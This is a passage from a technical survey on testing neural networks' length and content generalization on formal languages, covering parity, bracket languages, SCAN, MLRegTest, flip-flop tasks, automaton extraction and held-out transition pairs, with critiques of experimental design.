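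The published scores do not isolate the effect of the longer validation strings, because the score for the short set is an average over ten runs, while the score for the long set is the best test score among 40 runs. On parity, the simple RNN scored 71 percent with the short set and 100 percent with the long one, but some of the short-set runs probably produced perfect networks too. The standard deviation across those ten runs was 24 points, close to the largest possible for scores between 50 and 100 percent with that average. This implies that about four runs were nearly perfect and the other six were near chance. The whole difference could therefore come from reporting the best run instead of the average.

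When a model is chosen by its score on strings longer than those in training, for example strings of length 80, only lengths above 80 should count as new. Tests at those lengths still measure extrapolation, but they support a narrower conclusion. Selecting one of 1,000 saved versions conveys at most 10 bits of information, far too few to store answers for the $2^{80}$ binary strings of length 80, so a chosen network that is correct at length 500 must have learned nearly all of its procedure from the training strings. The selection can still distinguish a network that learned the rule from one that fits the short strings equally well but fails on longer ones. Success therefore shows that training can produce a rule that works at long lengths, but not that it tends to do so when the experimenter has only short strings.

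Choosing a network by its test score adds a further bias, because the test strings may happen to favor that network. With about 5,000 test strings, as in this study, the effect is small. If 40 networks all had a true accuracy of 90 percent, the best would typically score about 91 percent. Testing the chosen network on a fresh set removes this bias.

### Deciding where the output ends

When the output is a sequence, the network may also have to mark where the sequence ends, often by producing a special end-of-sequence symbol. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, found that training a network to predict this symbol can make the rest of its output worse at new lengths.

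In their first experiment, LSTMs predicted the next symbol in strings made from two types of brackets. The researchers trained half of the networks with an end symbol after every string and the other half without one. The test strings were about ten times as long as the training strings. Whenever a closing bracket was allowed, a network had to give the correct type more than 80 percent of the probability it assigned to closing brackets. The researchers averaged the results over the distances between matching brackets so that the many short-range pairs would not dominate the score. Each figure below is the median of five runs.

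| Deepest nesting | Training lengths | Test lengths | With end symbol | Without end symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 60% | 86% |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 68% | 98% |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 68% | 96% |

All of these networks were perfect at the trained lengths. Newman and colleagues plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and found clusters that corresponded to the brackets still open. In the networks trained with an end symbol, the clusters were stretched out, with the states in each sorted by position in the string. On longer strings, the states gathered at the far ends of the clusters or fell outside them. The networks trained without an end symbol showed much less of this sorting.

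The training lengths are probably the reason. In the depth-4 task, for example, no training string ended before symbol 88, even though all the brackets were often closed earlier. To predict the end symbol well, a network had to track its position, which is irrelevant to matching brackets. The end symbol was also unnecessary for finding the valid stopping points. A linear classifier, trained afterwards on the hidden states, identified these points in the longer strings with 92 to 100 percent accuracy for networks trained without an end symbol and 90 to 97 percent for networks trained with one.

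Newman and colleagues also used SCAN, a data set of commands for an imaginary robot. The command "walk left twice" becomes turn left, walk, turn left, walk. They trained LSTMs on commands that require short action sequences and tested them on commands that require longer ones, up to 48 actions. To separate wrong actions from stopping at the wrong point, they forced some outputs to the correct length. The scores are the percentages of sequences that were entirely correct, again as medians of five runs.

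| Longest training output | With end symbol, free to stop | With end symbol, correct length forced | Without end symbol, correct length forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 16 | 18 | 61 |
| 24 | 8 | 46 | 57 |
| 26 | 61 | 71 | 83 |
| 30 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| 40 | 85 | 95 | 100 |

With a training limit of 24, forcing the correct length raised the score from 8 to 46 percent, so many of the failures came from stopping at the wrong point. Even then, once the end symbol had become the most likely choice, the hidden state tended to stop changing, and the network repeated its last action or produced unrelated ones.

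SCAN's standard length test limits training examples to 22 actions, but it changes the content of the commands as well as their length. About 80 percent of the test commands use a pattern such as "walk around left thrice", which never occurs in training because it takes 24 actions by itself. Low scores on this test therefore can't be attributed to length alone. Once the limit reached 26, training included enough examples of the pattern for the networks without an end symbol to score at least 83 percent.

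Removing the end symbol did not help consistently in German-to-English translation. Newman and colleagues suggest that sentences contain other clues to their length. To be usable, a network without an end symbol also needs some other way to stop.

*Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models* (Wang, 2023) reports similar limits in models where one recurrent network encodes a string and another generates the output. The tasks included copying a string, reversing it and writing it twice. Training inputs had 6 to 15 letters, while the test at new lengths used inputs of 1 to 5 or 16 to 30 letters. On these three tasks, models with attention, which gives the second network access to all of the first network's hidden states, averaged above 99.7 percent accuracy at the trained lengths but only 19 to 38 percent at the new ones. Wang's headline scores are higher because they come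 from the best of three runs, chosen partly by accuracy at the new lengths.

In a harder task, the network had to write a string of $n$ letters $n$ times. The best simple RNN got 2 percent of outputs entirely right at the trained lengths, but on average the first 85 percent of each output was correct. It had learned to repeat the string but not when to stop. Wang also found that a recurrent network with a few hundred parameters could copy strings of 10,000 symbols if it wrote each symbol immediately after reading it. In that format, the network doesn't have to remember the string or determine where the output ends.

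When only entirely correct outputs count, a network's score can fall as outputs get longer even if its accuracy per symbol stays the same. A network that gets each symbol right 99 percent of the time, independently, produces 86 percent of 15-symbol outputs without error but only 74 percent of 30-symbol outputs.

### A checklist for a length test

- Use the same generating rule at every length, and check where the decisive symbols fall. Include invalid strings that differ from valid ones by a single edit.
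- Train at least ten seeds and report each score. If four runs in ten succeed, three seeds will all fail about 22 percent of the time, while ten seeds will all fail less than 1 percent of the time.
- Test at the longest training length, just above it, and at about 2, 4, 8 and 16 times that length. Include odd and even lengths, and add more lengths around any drop.
- Use at least 300 strings at each length. A network that is wrong once in a hundred strings will pass a test of ten strings 90 percent of the time, but a test of 300 only 5 percent of the time.
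- Plot accuracy against length for each seed, with separate curves for valid and invalid strings. Show the score that a network would get by always giving the same answer.
- State the lengths in the validation set and every decision that used them. Test the chosen network on fresh strings longer than any in that set.
- For sequence outputs, report accuracy per symbol and the share of outputs that are entirely correct, both with the network free to stop and with the correct length forced.

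## Crossing length with content in one experiment

When a network fails on long strings, the cause may be their length or something else that changes with it. A two-by-two design helps to separate these causes by testing the same network on short random, long random, short adversarial and long adversarial strings. Random strings come from the same generator as the training strings. Adversarial strings are deliberately hard, usually because a tiny change would reverse the correct answer.

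The length effect is the drop in accuracy from short to long strings with the same kind of content. The content effect is the drop from random to adversarial strings of the same length. If $A$ is accuracy, the interaction between them is

$$I = (A_{\text{short, random}} - A_{\text{long, random}}) - (A_{\text{short, adversarial}} - A_{\text{long, adversarial}})$$

When $I$ is zero, extra length costs the same with either kind of content. When $I$ is positive, it costs less on adversarial strings.

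### The MLRegTest experiment

The largest experiment of this kind uses van der Poel and colleagues' MLRegTest benchmark. A forerunner, *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (2017), compared strings of the lengths used in training (1 to 25) with longer strings (26 to 50) but had no adversarial strings.

MLRegTest contains 1,800 regular languages from 16 classes, with alphabets of 4, 16 or 64 letters. Some forbid a short substring, some require certain letters to appear in a given order, and some depend on the count of a letter modulo a prime number, as parity does. The smallest automaton for each language has between 2 and 613 states, with a median of 11.

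For each language, the researchers made training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings, half of them valid, with lengths from 20 to 29. The short tests use new strings of about the same lengths, and the long tests use strings with lengths from 31 to 50. The random strings come from the weighted sampling described in the previous section. The adversarial strings come in pairs, one valid and one invalid, that differ by a single insertion, deletion or replacement. Van der Poel and colleagues call these pairs the border of the language.

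One of the languages consists of all strings over 64 letters that do not contain aaaa. Suppose a network instead learns to reject any string containing aa. It rejects every invalid string, and wrongly rejects only about one in 170 of the short random valid ones. Its accuracy is 99.7 percent on short random strings and 99.5 percent on long ones. But a valid string that is one edit away from containing aaaa must already contain aa, so the network rejects every valid string in the adversarial sets and scores exactly 50 percent at both lengths. A length test with random strings would not reveal this error.

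The researchers trained a simple RNN, a GRU, an LSTM and a transformer on every training set for every language, which gave 1,800 × 3 × 4 = 21,600 models. Testing each model on all four test sets produced 86,400 scores. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Network | Short random | Long random | Short adversarial | Long adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 94.8 | 85.0 | 71.4 | 66.2 |
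| GRU | 97.6 | 96.6 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| LSTM | 94.7 | 91.1 | 74.8 | 71.3 |
| Transformer | 96.1 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 69.0 |

Subtracting these scores gives the following effects, in percentage points.

| Network | Length effect, random | Length effect, adversarial | Content effect, short | Content effect, long | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 9.8 | 5.2 | 23.4 | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| GRU | 1.0 | −0.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 1.1 |
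| LSTM | 3.6 | 3.5 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 0.1 |
| Transformer | 8.0 | 6.8 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 1.2 |

Content had a larger effect than length on every network. The GRU's accuracy barely dropped on longer strings, but it misclassified about one in six adversarial strings at either length.

The pairing makes the adversarial scores easier to interpret. A network that always gives both members of a pair the same answer gets exactly one of them right, so it scores 50 percent. A network with accuracy $a$ must have classified both members correctly in at least $2a - 1$ of the pairs. On the short adversarial strings, that minimum is 69 percent for the GRU, 50 percent for the LSTM and 43 percent for the simple RNN.

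The simple RNN's interaction of 4.6 points suggests that length matters less on adversarial strings, but its accuracy on those strings was already closer to chance and had less room to fall. As a share of its margin above 50 percent, the loss from extra length is 22 percent on random strings and 24 percent on adversarial ones, so the interaction nearly disappears. For the LSTM, the same calculation gives losses of 8 and 14 percent, which suggests that length matters more on adversarial strings. The interactions depend too much on how the loss is measured to support a conclusion about how length and content combine.

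### Two sets of averages

Van der Poel and colleagues also report averages over all four architectures of 94.4 percent for short random strings, 88.8 for long random, 78.1 for short adversarial and 73.4 for long adversarial. These should equal the column averages of the per-network table, but those are 95.8, 90.2, 76.6 and 72.8 percent. Both the preprint and the published journal version contain this mismatch.

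The four overall figures average 83.7 percent and the per-network table averages 83.9 percent, probably because they weight the classes differently. The classes contain between 30 and 300 languages each. For their statistical tests, the researchers first averaged the scores within each combination of class and alphabet size, which gives small classes as much influence as large ones. Counting the 16 published class averages equally gives a mean of 83.7 percent, while weighting them by number of languages gives about 83.9 percent.

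The content effect is about three times the length effect in the overall averages and nearly four times in the per-network table, so content has the larger effect under either weighting. The data and trained models from van der Poel and colleagues are public, so other researchers can recompute the averages.

### Does content matter more than length?

The ranking depends on how far the experimenter varies each factor. The longest strings in MLRegTest are 1.7 times the longest training length, while the strings in each adversarial pair are as close as two strings with opposite labels can be. The two networks that failed after length 300 in the 2025 study by Pert, Alrajeh and Russo would have shown no length effect at 1.7 times their training length and a 50-point effect at eight times. A fairer comparison would use several lengths and several degrees of difficulty, for example invalid strings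 one, two, four and eight edits away from the nearest valid string, where the language has such strings.

The training data also affect the size of the content effect. In MLRegTest, all training strings are random, so near misses are rare in many languages. Butoi and colleagues included many edited strings in both training and testing. On the language Repeat 01 and on brackets nested up to three deep, their best simple RNNs and LSTMs scored between 98 and 100 percent. Their best transformers still had trouble with invalid strings one or two edits from a valid one. This suggests that training on near misses can reduce the content effect for recurrent networks, although the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

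MLRegTest also has no training strings shorter than 20 symbols. Van der Poel and colleagues suggest this may be why their networks did worse on modular counting than those of Delétang and colleagues. In *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*, Soubki and Heinz (2023) tested three algorithms that build an automaton by merging states that seem equivalent. All three had lower average accuracy than the neural networks on MLRegTest, but adding shorter training strings improved them greatly. Whether short strings would help the neural networks as much is an open question.

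The differences between architectures are hard to interpret because the networks differed in size and learning rate as well as in their update rules. The researchers chose one group of settings for each architecture, using 32 languages with 16-letter alphabets and training sets of 10,000 strings. The resulting LSTMs had about 550,000 parameters, roughly 40 times as many as the GRUs, and the simple RNNs had between 17,000 and 19,000. The GRUs' learning rate was 0.01, a hundred times that of the LSTMs and simple RNNs.

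The lower learning rate may have seriously hurt performance with the smallest training sets. With 1,000 strings, batches of 64 and 64 passes through the data, each network received only 1,024 updates. The largest training sets gave about 100,000 updates, so the effect of more data cannot be separated from that of longer training. Average accuracy over all four tests rose from 72.0 percent with the smallest sets to 90.1 percent with the largest for the LSTM, from 73.6 to 83.9 percent for the simple RNN, and from 84.3 to 93.9 percent for the GRU. The GRU's resistance to length therefore cannot be attributed to its gates alone.

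Some recent experiments use much longer strings but do not vary content independently of length. *Structured Linear CDEs* (2025) trains models on lengths 3 to 40 and tests them up to length 256. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) covers 125 regular languages, training transformers up to length 50 and testing them up to length 500. Neither design can separate the effect of length from the effect of content that changes with length.

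### Why parity ties length to the number of ones

In two of the 16 MLRegTest classes, length mattered more than content. One is defined by the order in which certain letters appear, and the researchers do not explain why it is an exception. The other is modular counting, and the example of parity suggests a reason. Suppose the valid strings are those with an even number of a's. Every string then has a neighbour with the opposite label, because adding or removing a single a always changes whether the count is even. The adversarial pairs therefore look much like random strings, and the adversarial test is hardly a content shift.

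For parity, the number of ones is a more useful aspect of content to vary. It equals the length times the share of ones, so if the length increases, the number of ones, their share, or both must change. The chance that 100 fair coin flips give ten or fewer ones is less than one in ten quadrillion, so after training on strings of length 10, nearly every test string of length 100 has a number of ones that never occurred in training.

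This matters for a network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the total is odd. *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning and Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (2023) notes that such a method can fail on longer strings or on strings with a different share of ones, because both produce totals absent from the training data.

MLRegTest has nearly the opposite problem. In its parity language with 16 letters, a random string of length 40 contains only 2.5 a's on average. About 98 percent of the long random strings have six or fewer. Even a training set of 1,000 strings should include a few with six a's. A network that memorized the answer for each count of a's up to six and guessed on higher counts would therefore score about 99 percent on either long test.

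With 1,000 training strings, the GRU scored 99.96 percent on the long adversarial test for this language, while the simple RNN and LSTM scored at chance. The GRU therefore did better than that stored list would, but few of the test strings could distinguish the two.

### A control for parity

An experimenter can separate the effects of sequence length and the number of ones by limiting both in training. For example, they could draw a length from 1 to 40, then a number of ones no greater than 20, and place the ones at random. Odd and even numbers of ones should be equally common. The experimenter then tests the network on five test sets.

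| Test set | Length | Number of ones | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 1–40 | 0–20 | Nothing |
| Short, many ones | 39–40 | 21–36 | Number of ones |
| Long, few ones | 200–201 | 0–20 | Length |
| Long, many ones | 200–201 | 21–36 | Both |
| Long, fair coin | 200–201 | About 100 | Both, with far more ones |

The fair-coin set is the usual length test, and the other four form a two-by-two design. The share of ones stays within the trained range in every test set, because training strings can have as few as two ones at length 40 and as many as twelve at length 12.

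The tests need both odd and even lengths. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network that updates each state entry only by multiplying it by a number that depends on the input symbol. An entry in this network can change sign at every 0 instead of every 1. Its sign then shows whether the number of zeros is odd, which gives the parity of the ones only if you know whether the length is odd or even. If all the training strings had length 40, this network could classify them all correctly. It would also be right on every string of length 200 but wrong on every string of length 201, even with the number of ones unchanged. Training on a mixture of odd and even lengths would penalise this solution.

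The short strings with many ones also need some zeros. In a string made only of ones, the parity of the ones is the parity of the length, so a network only needs to reverse its state at every step. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) shows that adding a layer with fixed negative multipliers to a Mamba-like network lets it solve this special case. Mixed strings require a layer whose multipliers can be negative and also depend on the input.

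Another difficulty is that long strings with few ones contain long runs of zeros. If ten ones are placed at random in a string of length 200, the longest run averages about 52 zeros, more than any training string could contain. A failure could then come from the length of the run rather than the length of the string. A second version of this test set could spread the ones out, varying their spacing slightly, so that a string of length 200 with 20 ones would have runs of about nine zeros. This works only for strings of up to 860 symbols, the longest possible with at most 20 ones and no run of more than 40 zeros.

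The table lists the main patterns for a network that passes the in-distribution test.

| Short, many ones | Long, few ones | Long, many ones | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Neither factor causes failure in this range |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The network depends on totals it saw in training |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The network depends on position or length, or loses information over many steps |
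| Right | Right | Wrong | Each factor is harmless alone, but together they cause failure |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The network has stored training strings, or both factors cause failure |

If the network passes all four of these tests but fails on the fair-coin strings, the likely cause is the much larger number of ones. For example, each 1 might add a small error to the hidden state, and the accumulated error might cause failures only after 36 or more ones. To test this, the experimenter could keep the length at 200 and raise the number of ones in steps from 36 to 100.

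### Results from similar controls

*ALTA* (2024) reports a similar experiment on transformers, with training lengths up to 20, test lengths up to 40 and accuracy plotted against both length and the number of ones. The researchers wrote three parity programs and converted them into transformer weights, and all three were perfect. They then removed every part of each program that the training strings did not use, to see how what remained would fail.

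The three reduced programs differed in which strings they could handle. One processed the string position by position and had no instructions for positions beyond 20, so it failed on longer strings. Another counted the ones and looked up the parity of the total. It could handle longer strings, but not totals above 20. The third passed the running parity from each symbol to the next using only their relative positions, and it remained correct at every length. Transformers trained in the ordinary way behaved like the program that counted the ones, handling some longer strings but not larger totals.

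The *ALTA* data contain no short strings with an untrained number of ones, because training strings of length 20 can have up to 20 ones. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) covers this missing case by fixing the length at 30. Transformers fine-tuned on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect within that range and close to chance outside it, so a new number of ones was enough to cause failure even when the length stayed the same.

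In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), an LSTM kept perfect accuracy on parity when the researchers changed the share of ones, the number of ones or the length, while Transformers lost accuracy in all three tests. The experiment did not cross these factors, but this matters less for the LSTM. Longer random strings usually contain more ones, so a perfect score on them rules out failure from either cause over the tested range. Crossing length with content is most useful after a network fails the ordinary length test, because either factor could have caused the failure.

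## Changing the content while the length stays fixed

A network can fail on strings of a familiar length if their content differs enough from its training data, as the one-edit adversarial pairs in MLRegTest showed. Testers can also change the content by making patterns that are rare in training common in the test set, searching for individual strings that the network gets wrong, or keeping a pattern out of the training data and putting it in every test string.

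### Reweighting: the flip-flop task

The mildest change alters only how often each kind of string occurs. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) made this change in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, using a task that requires remembering one bit. Each string alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction w (write) stores the bit after it, i (ignore) marks a bit that doesn't matter, and r (read) must be followed by the bit stored most recently. After w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 r, the correct answer is 0.

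Every string has 512 tokens, made up of 256 instructions that are each followed by a bit. The first instruction is always a write and the last a read. The generator draws the others independently, with the probabilities below. The last two columns give the sizes of the test sets.

| Data | Ignore | Write | Read | Test strings | Reads in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as training | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 26,508 |
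| Sparse | 98% | 1% | 1% | 100,000 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 45% | 45% | 3,000 | 345,781 |

The training mix could have produced any of the test strings, but it rarely produces long stretches without a write. If a write has probability $p$, the chance that $k$ instructions in a row contain no write is $(1-p)^k$. For 100 instructions, this is $0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$ in training and $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ in the sparse test. Liu and colleagues trained an LSTM on 8,000 strings, which would contain only three or four reads that follow 100 instructions without a write. The sparse test contains about 93,000 such reads, more than a quarter of all its reads.

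The sparse test is therefore good at exposing a memory that fades. If a network kept a bit for 68 instructions and then lost it, the loss would affect about 0.05 percent of reads in an in-distribution test but 40 percent in the sparse test. The dense test can expose a network that lets old bits interfere with new ones, because its strings have about 115 writes each, compared with 26 in training.

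The LSTM had one layer of 128 units. Liu and colleagues trained it 100 times, and all 100 networks answered every read correctly in both the sparse and the dense test. About 7,800 of the sparse strings contain no write after the first instruction, so the network had to remember the first bit written across 254 instructions. The longest such gap in its training data was probably about 110. A perfect score on 100,000 strings implies, with 95 percent confidence, that the network would fail on fewer than about three in 100,000 strings from the same generator.

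Transformers did worse, even with 20 times as much training. The main model had six layers and 19 million parameters, and the researchers trained it 500 times. It made no errors on the training mix but made scattered errors on both the sparse and the dense test. The error rate varied widely between seeds and even from one point in training to another. Changing the model's size and the training procedure reduced the errors, but only changing the data came close to eliminating them. When the researchers trained on an equal mixture of all three distributions, 6 of 25 runs made no detectable errors. The architecture can therefore represent a solution that works on all three. But once the training data include sparse and dense strings, those tests no longer measure how the model handles a shift in content.

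### Later flip-flop results

Mamba, an affine network, also passes the sparse test. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, trained a one-layer version that reached zero error on both the training mix and the sparse strings after about 1,400 steps, compared with 500 for the LSTM. An affine network can solve the task by multiplying the stored value by 1 to keep it and by 0 to erase it before storing a new one. Mamba's multipliers cover this range but can't take the negative values that parity requires.

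Sarrof and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. With finite precision, networks whose multipliers are never negative can handle a regular language at every length exactly when the language is star-free, meaning that recognising it never requires counting modulo some number. The flip-flop language is star-free but parity is not, so a perfect flip-flop score gives no reason to expect that a network can learn parity.

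The update must also depend on the input. In *mGRADE*, Torchet, Metzner and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on the same task and tested them on sparse strings of 512 tokens. Their model, which combines a gated recurrence with a short convolution, recalled 99.6 percent of the bits correctly. A linear recurrence that applies the same matrix at every step scored 88.5 percent, even with the same kind of convolution added. This recurrence can't both keep its state unchanged during ignore instructions and replace it at a write, so its errors may come from the architecture rather than the change in content. Torchet and colleagues prove that one layer of their model can solve the task at any length, so its remaining errors, about one read in 250, come from training.

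Transformers can do better than the 2023 results suggested. *PaTH Attention* (2025) compares four types of one-layer transformer. One with a widely used position encoding got 40.3 percent of the sparse reads wrong. It also got 6.9 percent wrong on the training mix, so it had not fully learned the task even there. PaTH attention compares two positions using a product of transformations, one for each token between them, much as a recurrence would. Its error rate was zero on the training mix and the dense strings, and 0.0001 percent on the sparse ones.

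LSTMs do not always retain information as well as they did on the flip-flop task. In *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), LSTMs and GRUs were trained to identify an image after a delay of up to 20 steps. At longer delays their accuracy declined, though not to chance. The size of the decline depended on the training procedure, even though the procedures gave similar scores at the trained delays. A longer delay also makes the sequence longer, so the test is partly a length shift. The flip-flop training data include a few very long gaps, which may help a network learn to keep a bit indefinitely, whereas the training delays in the image task never exceeded 20 steps.

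### A harder flip-flop task

Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, added an instruction that cancels the most recent write. If the network reads "write 1, write 0, undo", the stored bit becomes 1 again. The network therefore has to remember earlier bits in order, as if it had a stack.

Zhou trained a two-layer Mamba-2 network on strings of up to 50 tokens, with 5 percent writes and 5 percent undos. It answered every read correctly in 98.55 percent of new strings of those lengths, and in 87.35 percent of strings with 51 to 100 tokens. Zhou then tested it on strings of at most 50 tokens that began with 11 writes followed by 10 undos. Accuracy fell to 41.10 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Changing the content lowered accuracy far more than doubling the maximum length did. The training generator could have produced these strings, but the chance of ten more writes after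 the first and then ten undos is about 1 in $10^{26}$, so the training data almost certainly contained none.

Zhou attributes the failure to a shortcut that flips the current bit at each undo. Flipping gives the right answer after "write 1, write 0, undo", but after "write 1, write 1, undo" it gives 0 instead of 1. This cannot be the whole explanation, because flipping alone predicts a score of 50 percent, not 41. Ten flips return the bit to its last written value, which would match the first written value half the time if the bits were independent. Zhou used only one random seed. Zhou also notes that Mamba-2 has not been proved able to represent the correct solution, so the failure may not be due to training.

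### Searching: automata from queries and counterexamples

A random test is unlikely to reveal errors that occur on only a few strings in a million. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) introduced a method that searches for such errors while building a finite automaton that imitates the network. The method uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a particular string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, which is a string the automaton misclassifies.

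The network answers a membership query by classifying the string. Equivalence queries are harder because no one can check the network on every possible string. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by sorting the network's hidden states into groups and comparing the groups with the states of the proposed automaton.

Suppose a network is trained on parity and learns to count the ones in each string, but stops counting at three. It answers "odd" for a count of one or three and "even" for zero or two. It is right on every string with up to three ones, but it answers "odd" for every string with four or more.

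1. L* asks about the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. The network answers even, even, odd, odd and even. Two states are enough to explain these answers, so L* proposes the correct parity automaton.
2. The equivalence check starts with all hidden states in one group. The empty string and the string 1 both lead to this group, but the proposed automaton puts them in different states. The network's answers on both strings agree with the automaton, so the grouping is too coarse. The method splits the group.
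3. Suppose that the hidden state after 11 first falls into the group for 1, and the state after 111 into the group for 11. The method splits the groups again in each case, which leaves one group for each count from zero to three.
4. The string 1111 leads to the same hidden state as 111, but the automaton calls 111 odd and 1111 even. The method asks the network about both strings. It answers "odd" for 1111, which disagrees with the automaton, so 1111 is a counterexample.
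5. L* now looks for endings that separate strings it had treated as equivalent. Adding 11 to the empty string gives an even answer, but adding 11 to 11 gives an odd one. Adding 1 to the string 1 gives an even answer, but adding 1 to 111 gives an odd one. The new automaton therefore has four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more ones.

The final automaton shows that the network misclassifies every string in which the number of ones is even and at least four. A single misclassified string would not have revealed this pattern.

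The check can also miss an error. If the hidden states after the empty string and after 11 had fallen into the same group in step 3, the method would have found no conflict, because both strings have even parity, and it would have accepted the parity automaton without trying 1111. Weiss and colleagues reduce this risk by making the first split much finer than the later ones. They also state that agreement between the automaton and the groups doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network.

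A counterexample always shows a real disagreement between the network and the proposed automaton, but either one may be wrong about the intended language, so the tester has to check the network's output on each counterexample against the correct label. When the correct automaton is known, the tester can skip L* and give it directly to the equivalence check. Any counterexample is then an error by the network.

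### The email-address network

Weiss and colleagues examined several networks, including an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. The search soon found that it accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign. The search also found four other counterexamples, which the network had classified correctly and the proposed automaton had not.

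In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexamples beyond one that the researchers had supplied. The alphabet has 38 symbols, so only about one in 2.3 million random six-character strings consists of two letters or digits followed by .net. The researchers made the test set's invalid strings by changing valid addresses in up to nine places, so the set measured accuracy only on the kinds of invalid strings that this procedure tends to produce.

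L* did not find a usable automaton for the email network. After 178 seconds it proposed one with 134 states, which did little better than guessing on the training strings, and it later ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what this network learned. The failed extraction doesn't show that the network stored its training strings, since it could be following a complicated but general procedure.

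Extraction works much better when the network has learned a simple rule. Weiss and colleagues generated 54 random regular languages, trained a GRU or LSTM on each, and limited extraction to 30 seconds per network. In 36 cases, the method recovered exactly the language used in training. In one other case, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly, the kind of mistake described above.

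The order of the counterexamples can also be informative. For a GRU trained on balanced brackets with letters mixed in, L* built an automaton that handled one more level of nesting after each early counterexample, up to a depth of eight. The search then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had classified about 44,600 training strings correctly without a single error. When random sampling replaced the search, the automaton only reached a depth of two.

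The method can search at any length, but it returns the shortest counterexample available, so many of the errors it finds are on short strings with unusual content. A tester can study content alone by restricting the search to lengths used in training.

### Withholding: pairs that never occur in training

A tester can guarantee that a pattern is new by keeping it out of the training data. Suppose a network learns parity from strings in which two ones never occur side by side, and the test strings all contain 11. The pair is new, but the training data cover every step of the two-state machine that computes parity. In 101, for example, the machine is in the Odd state when it reads the last 1, just as it is when it reads the second 1 of 11. The test therefore shows whether the network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state.

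A network can fail this test without having memorized its training strings. Delétang and colleagues found a parity network whose hidden states recorded both the current parity and the latest symbol. If 11 never appeared in such a network's training strings, the network would not have been trained to process a 1 right after another 1. It could have learned a general procedure that works on strings of any length without adjacent 1s but fails on 11 because that step is missing.

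More tests can separate the possible explanations. The table assumes that the first three columns use new strings wherever possible.

| Trained length, without the pair | Trained length, with the pair | Longer, without the pair | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The network never learned the task, or stored only the strings it saw |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The network stored answers for all strings of the trained type, or has both a missing step and a length limit |
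| Right | Wrong | Right | The network learned a general procedure with a missing step |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The pair is harmless, but length causes failure |

Lee (2026), in *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking*, applied this idea to a permutation task. The task is like tracking two rows of three cups. Each row has six possible orders, so there are 36 arrangements. Of the four input symbols, $a_0$ and $a_1$ rearrange the first row, and $a_2$ and $a_3$ rearrange the second. After reading a sequence, the network must report the final arrangement.

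In the main experiment, $a_0$ and $a_2$ are never adjacent in training, but every test sequence contains them side by side in both orders. Lee trained on sequences of length 8 and tested on lengths from 4,096 to 1,048,576. At the longest length, Lee's model was right on all 250 test sequences. A GRU was right on 2, a state space model on 3, and a model that ignores the order of the symbols on 6. Guessing would get about 7 right.

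### Why the baseline failures say little about memorisation

Lee argues that the other models' failure supports the view that the test blocks one direct way to succeed by memorising pairs. But the failure could have simpler explanations. Each model trained on only 200 sequences, in batches of 40, for five passes through the data. That makes 25 weight updates, which may be too few to learn the task at all. On a separate task where order also mattered, the same types of model scored between 16 and 19 percent after training on 1,000 sequences, close to the 17 percent expected by chance with six possible answers.

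The change in length is another possible cause. The shortest test sequences in the main experiment are 512 times as long as the training sequences. Training on such short sequences may also be a problem, since Delétang and colleagues found that networks with a stack failed to learn string reversal from strings of fewer than 10 symbols. Requiring the withheld pairs in the test sequences adds little, because a random sequence of length 4,096 would contain each pair about 256 times anyway.

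A test at length 8 would isolate the effect of the withheld pairs. Of the 65,536 possible sequences of that length, 28,642 contain neither pair. An experimenter could train a network on some of these, test it on others, and then test it on the 36,894 sequences that contain at least one of the pairs. Passing the first test and failing the second would show an effect of the pairs, since the length stays the same.

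The withheld pairs in the main experiment are also relatively easy to handle, because $a_0$ and $a_2$ act on different rows and give the same result in either order. A network that tracked the two rows separately would not need to see them together. Lee therefore repeated the experiment with pairs that act on the same row, where order matters, and found the same pattern of results. Even then, training can include $a_0\,a_2\,a_1$ and $a_1\,a_2\,a_0$. The middle symbol does not change the first row, so the network can still learn from these sequences how the order of $a_0$ and $a_1$ affects that row.

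A further experiment with five objects excluded so many training sequences that the other models could not have succeeded. This task has only two symbols, $r$ and $s$, and the training data exclude both $rs$ and $sr$, so the only training sequences of length 8 are eight $r$'s or eight $s$'s. From these sequences, a model trained only on final answers would see just 2 of the 120 possible arrangements of the objects. Its failure on mixed sequences would not be evidence of whether it tends to memorise.

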